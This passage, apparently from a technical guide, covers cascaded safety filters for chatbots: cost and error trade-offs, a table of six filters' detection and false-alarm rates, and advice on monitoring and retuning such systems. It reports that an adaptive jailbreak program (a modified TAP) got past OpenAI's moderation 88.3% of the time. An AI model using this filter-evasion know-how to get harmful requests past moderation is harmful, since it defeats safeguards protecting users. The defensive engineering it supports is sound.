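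Kramár and colleagues compared systems using a weighted error rate that counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe alone scored 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%. Together they had a lower error rate than either, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The team warns that the error bars are wide. They also chose the best combination using the test results, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

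The study reports in one place that the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another about 3%. At 8%, a fiftieth of the cost is possible only if those prompts were much shorter than average. A developer who wants to copy the design should measure the cost on their own service's traffic.

A cascade can be more accurate than its expensive judge alone only if the cheap stage confidently gets right some items that the judge would have got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found few such cases among models that grade written work. Errors shared by the cheap and expensive judges were most common where the cheap judge was most confident, and a cascade never rechecks those decisions. Developers can rely on a cascade more for saving money than for improving accuracy.

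### Running every filter at once

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* tested ten kinds of jailbreak against six filters and found that nearly all of them could be detected by at least one filter. This seems to be a strong reason to use all six.

But one of the six, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless prompt in the comparison, so any system that blocks whatever PromptGuard flags would have blocked everything in that test. The table shows how the filters handled plain harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topics.

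| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 as an LLM judge | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

The five filters other than PromptGuard would together flag about 36% of these harmless requests if their errors were independent. The true figure must be between 14%, if the other four flag only requests that o3 also flags, and 43%, if no two filters flag the same request. Ordinary traffic contains few requests like these, one of which asked for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology.

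The finding doesn't depend entirely on PromptGuard. When o3 checked both the prompt and the answer, it let through at most 9% of the samples for any combination of attack and model, but it cost almost a cent per sample, or about $96,000 a day for the chatbot service. If a first stage sent o3 only a tenth of the traffic, that would fall to about $9,600 a day.

Attackers can also adapt to a filter. The researchers changed an attack program called TAP so that it kept trying until its output passed OpenAI's moderation service as well. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no filter. The average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The researchers didn't test an attack that adapts to several filters at once, so their results don't show how much extra protection a combination would give against a determined attacker.

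### Keeping a borrowed stage in service

A cascade that works at launch can get worse without any visible fault, because the users, the attacks and the tools all change. The operator needs a record of each decision that contains:

- the version of every tool and model, including any embedding model, since a threshold suits only one
- the threshold, keyword list or judge's instructions in force at the time
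- each stage's score and the final decision

To check whether the first stage's threshold should be lower, the operator can send some prompts that scored just below it to the costly gate and have a person review what that gate flags. The results show how many more harmful prompts a lower threshold would catch and how many more false alarms it would cause.

The operator also needs a random sample of everything the first stage passed, because some harmful prompts score far from the threshold. Reading the sample by hand is a slow way to find them. In the example cascade, the first stage passes about 9 million prompts a day, of which 200 are harmful, so a person reading 500 a day would find one about every three months.

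The second gate can do most of the checking for harmful prompts that the first stage missed. If the operator sends it a random 1% of the prompts that the first stage passed, it will check about 90,000 more a day, 9% more than before. It will flag about 900, which two reviewers can read, and about two of those will be harmful. In 30 days, the reviewers will find about 57 harmful prompts. This check can't find prompts that both gates miss, so the operator should also regularly run a set of known harmful prompts through the whole cascade.

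Reviewers will find that some apparent errors aren't mistakes by the filter. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a filter for chatbot answers, examined 3,107 apparent errors on test data. Two-thirds were mistakes by the filter, and the rest involved wrong labels in the test data or disagreements about policy.

Correcting false alarms carelessly can also damage a trained stage. The HaloGuard team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe and retrained the filter. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered detection by 17 percentage points, because the filter began to classify whole topics as safe. The team then paired every safe example with a similarly worded unsafe answer to the same prompt. An operator who adds wrongly blocked questions to the training data should also add harmful questions on the same topics.

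The operator should decide before launch what would lead them to replace the tool. Sometimes the supplier sets the date, as with Perspective's closure at the end of 2026. Otherwise, the operator can set a date for comparing the borrowed stage with current purpose-built filters, and choose a test result that would bring the comparison forward. In the example, the operator might tolerate up to 300 harmful prompts a day getting past the first stage. At that rate, the monthly sample would contain about 86 of them instead of 57, a rise unlikely to occur by chance. If reviewers find that many, the operator should loosen the first stage's threshold at once and start testing a replacement.
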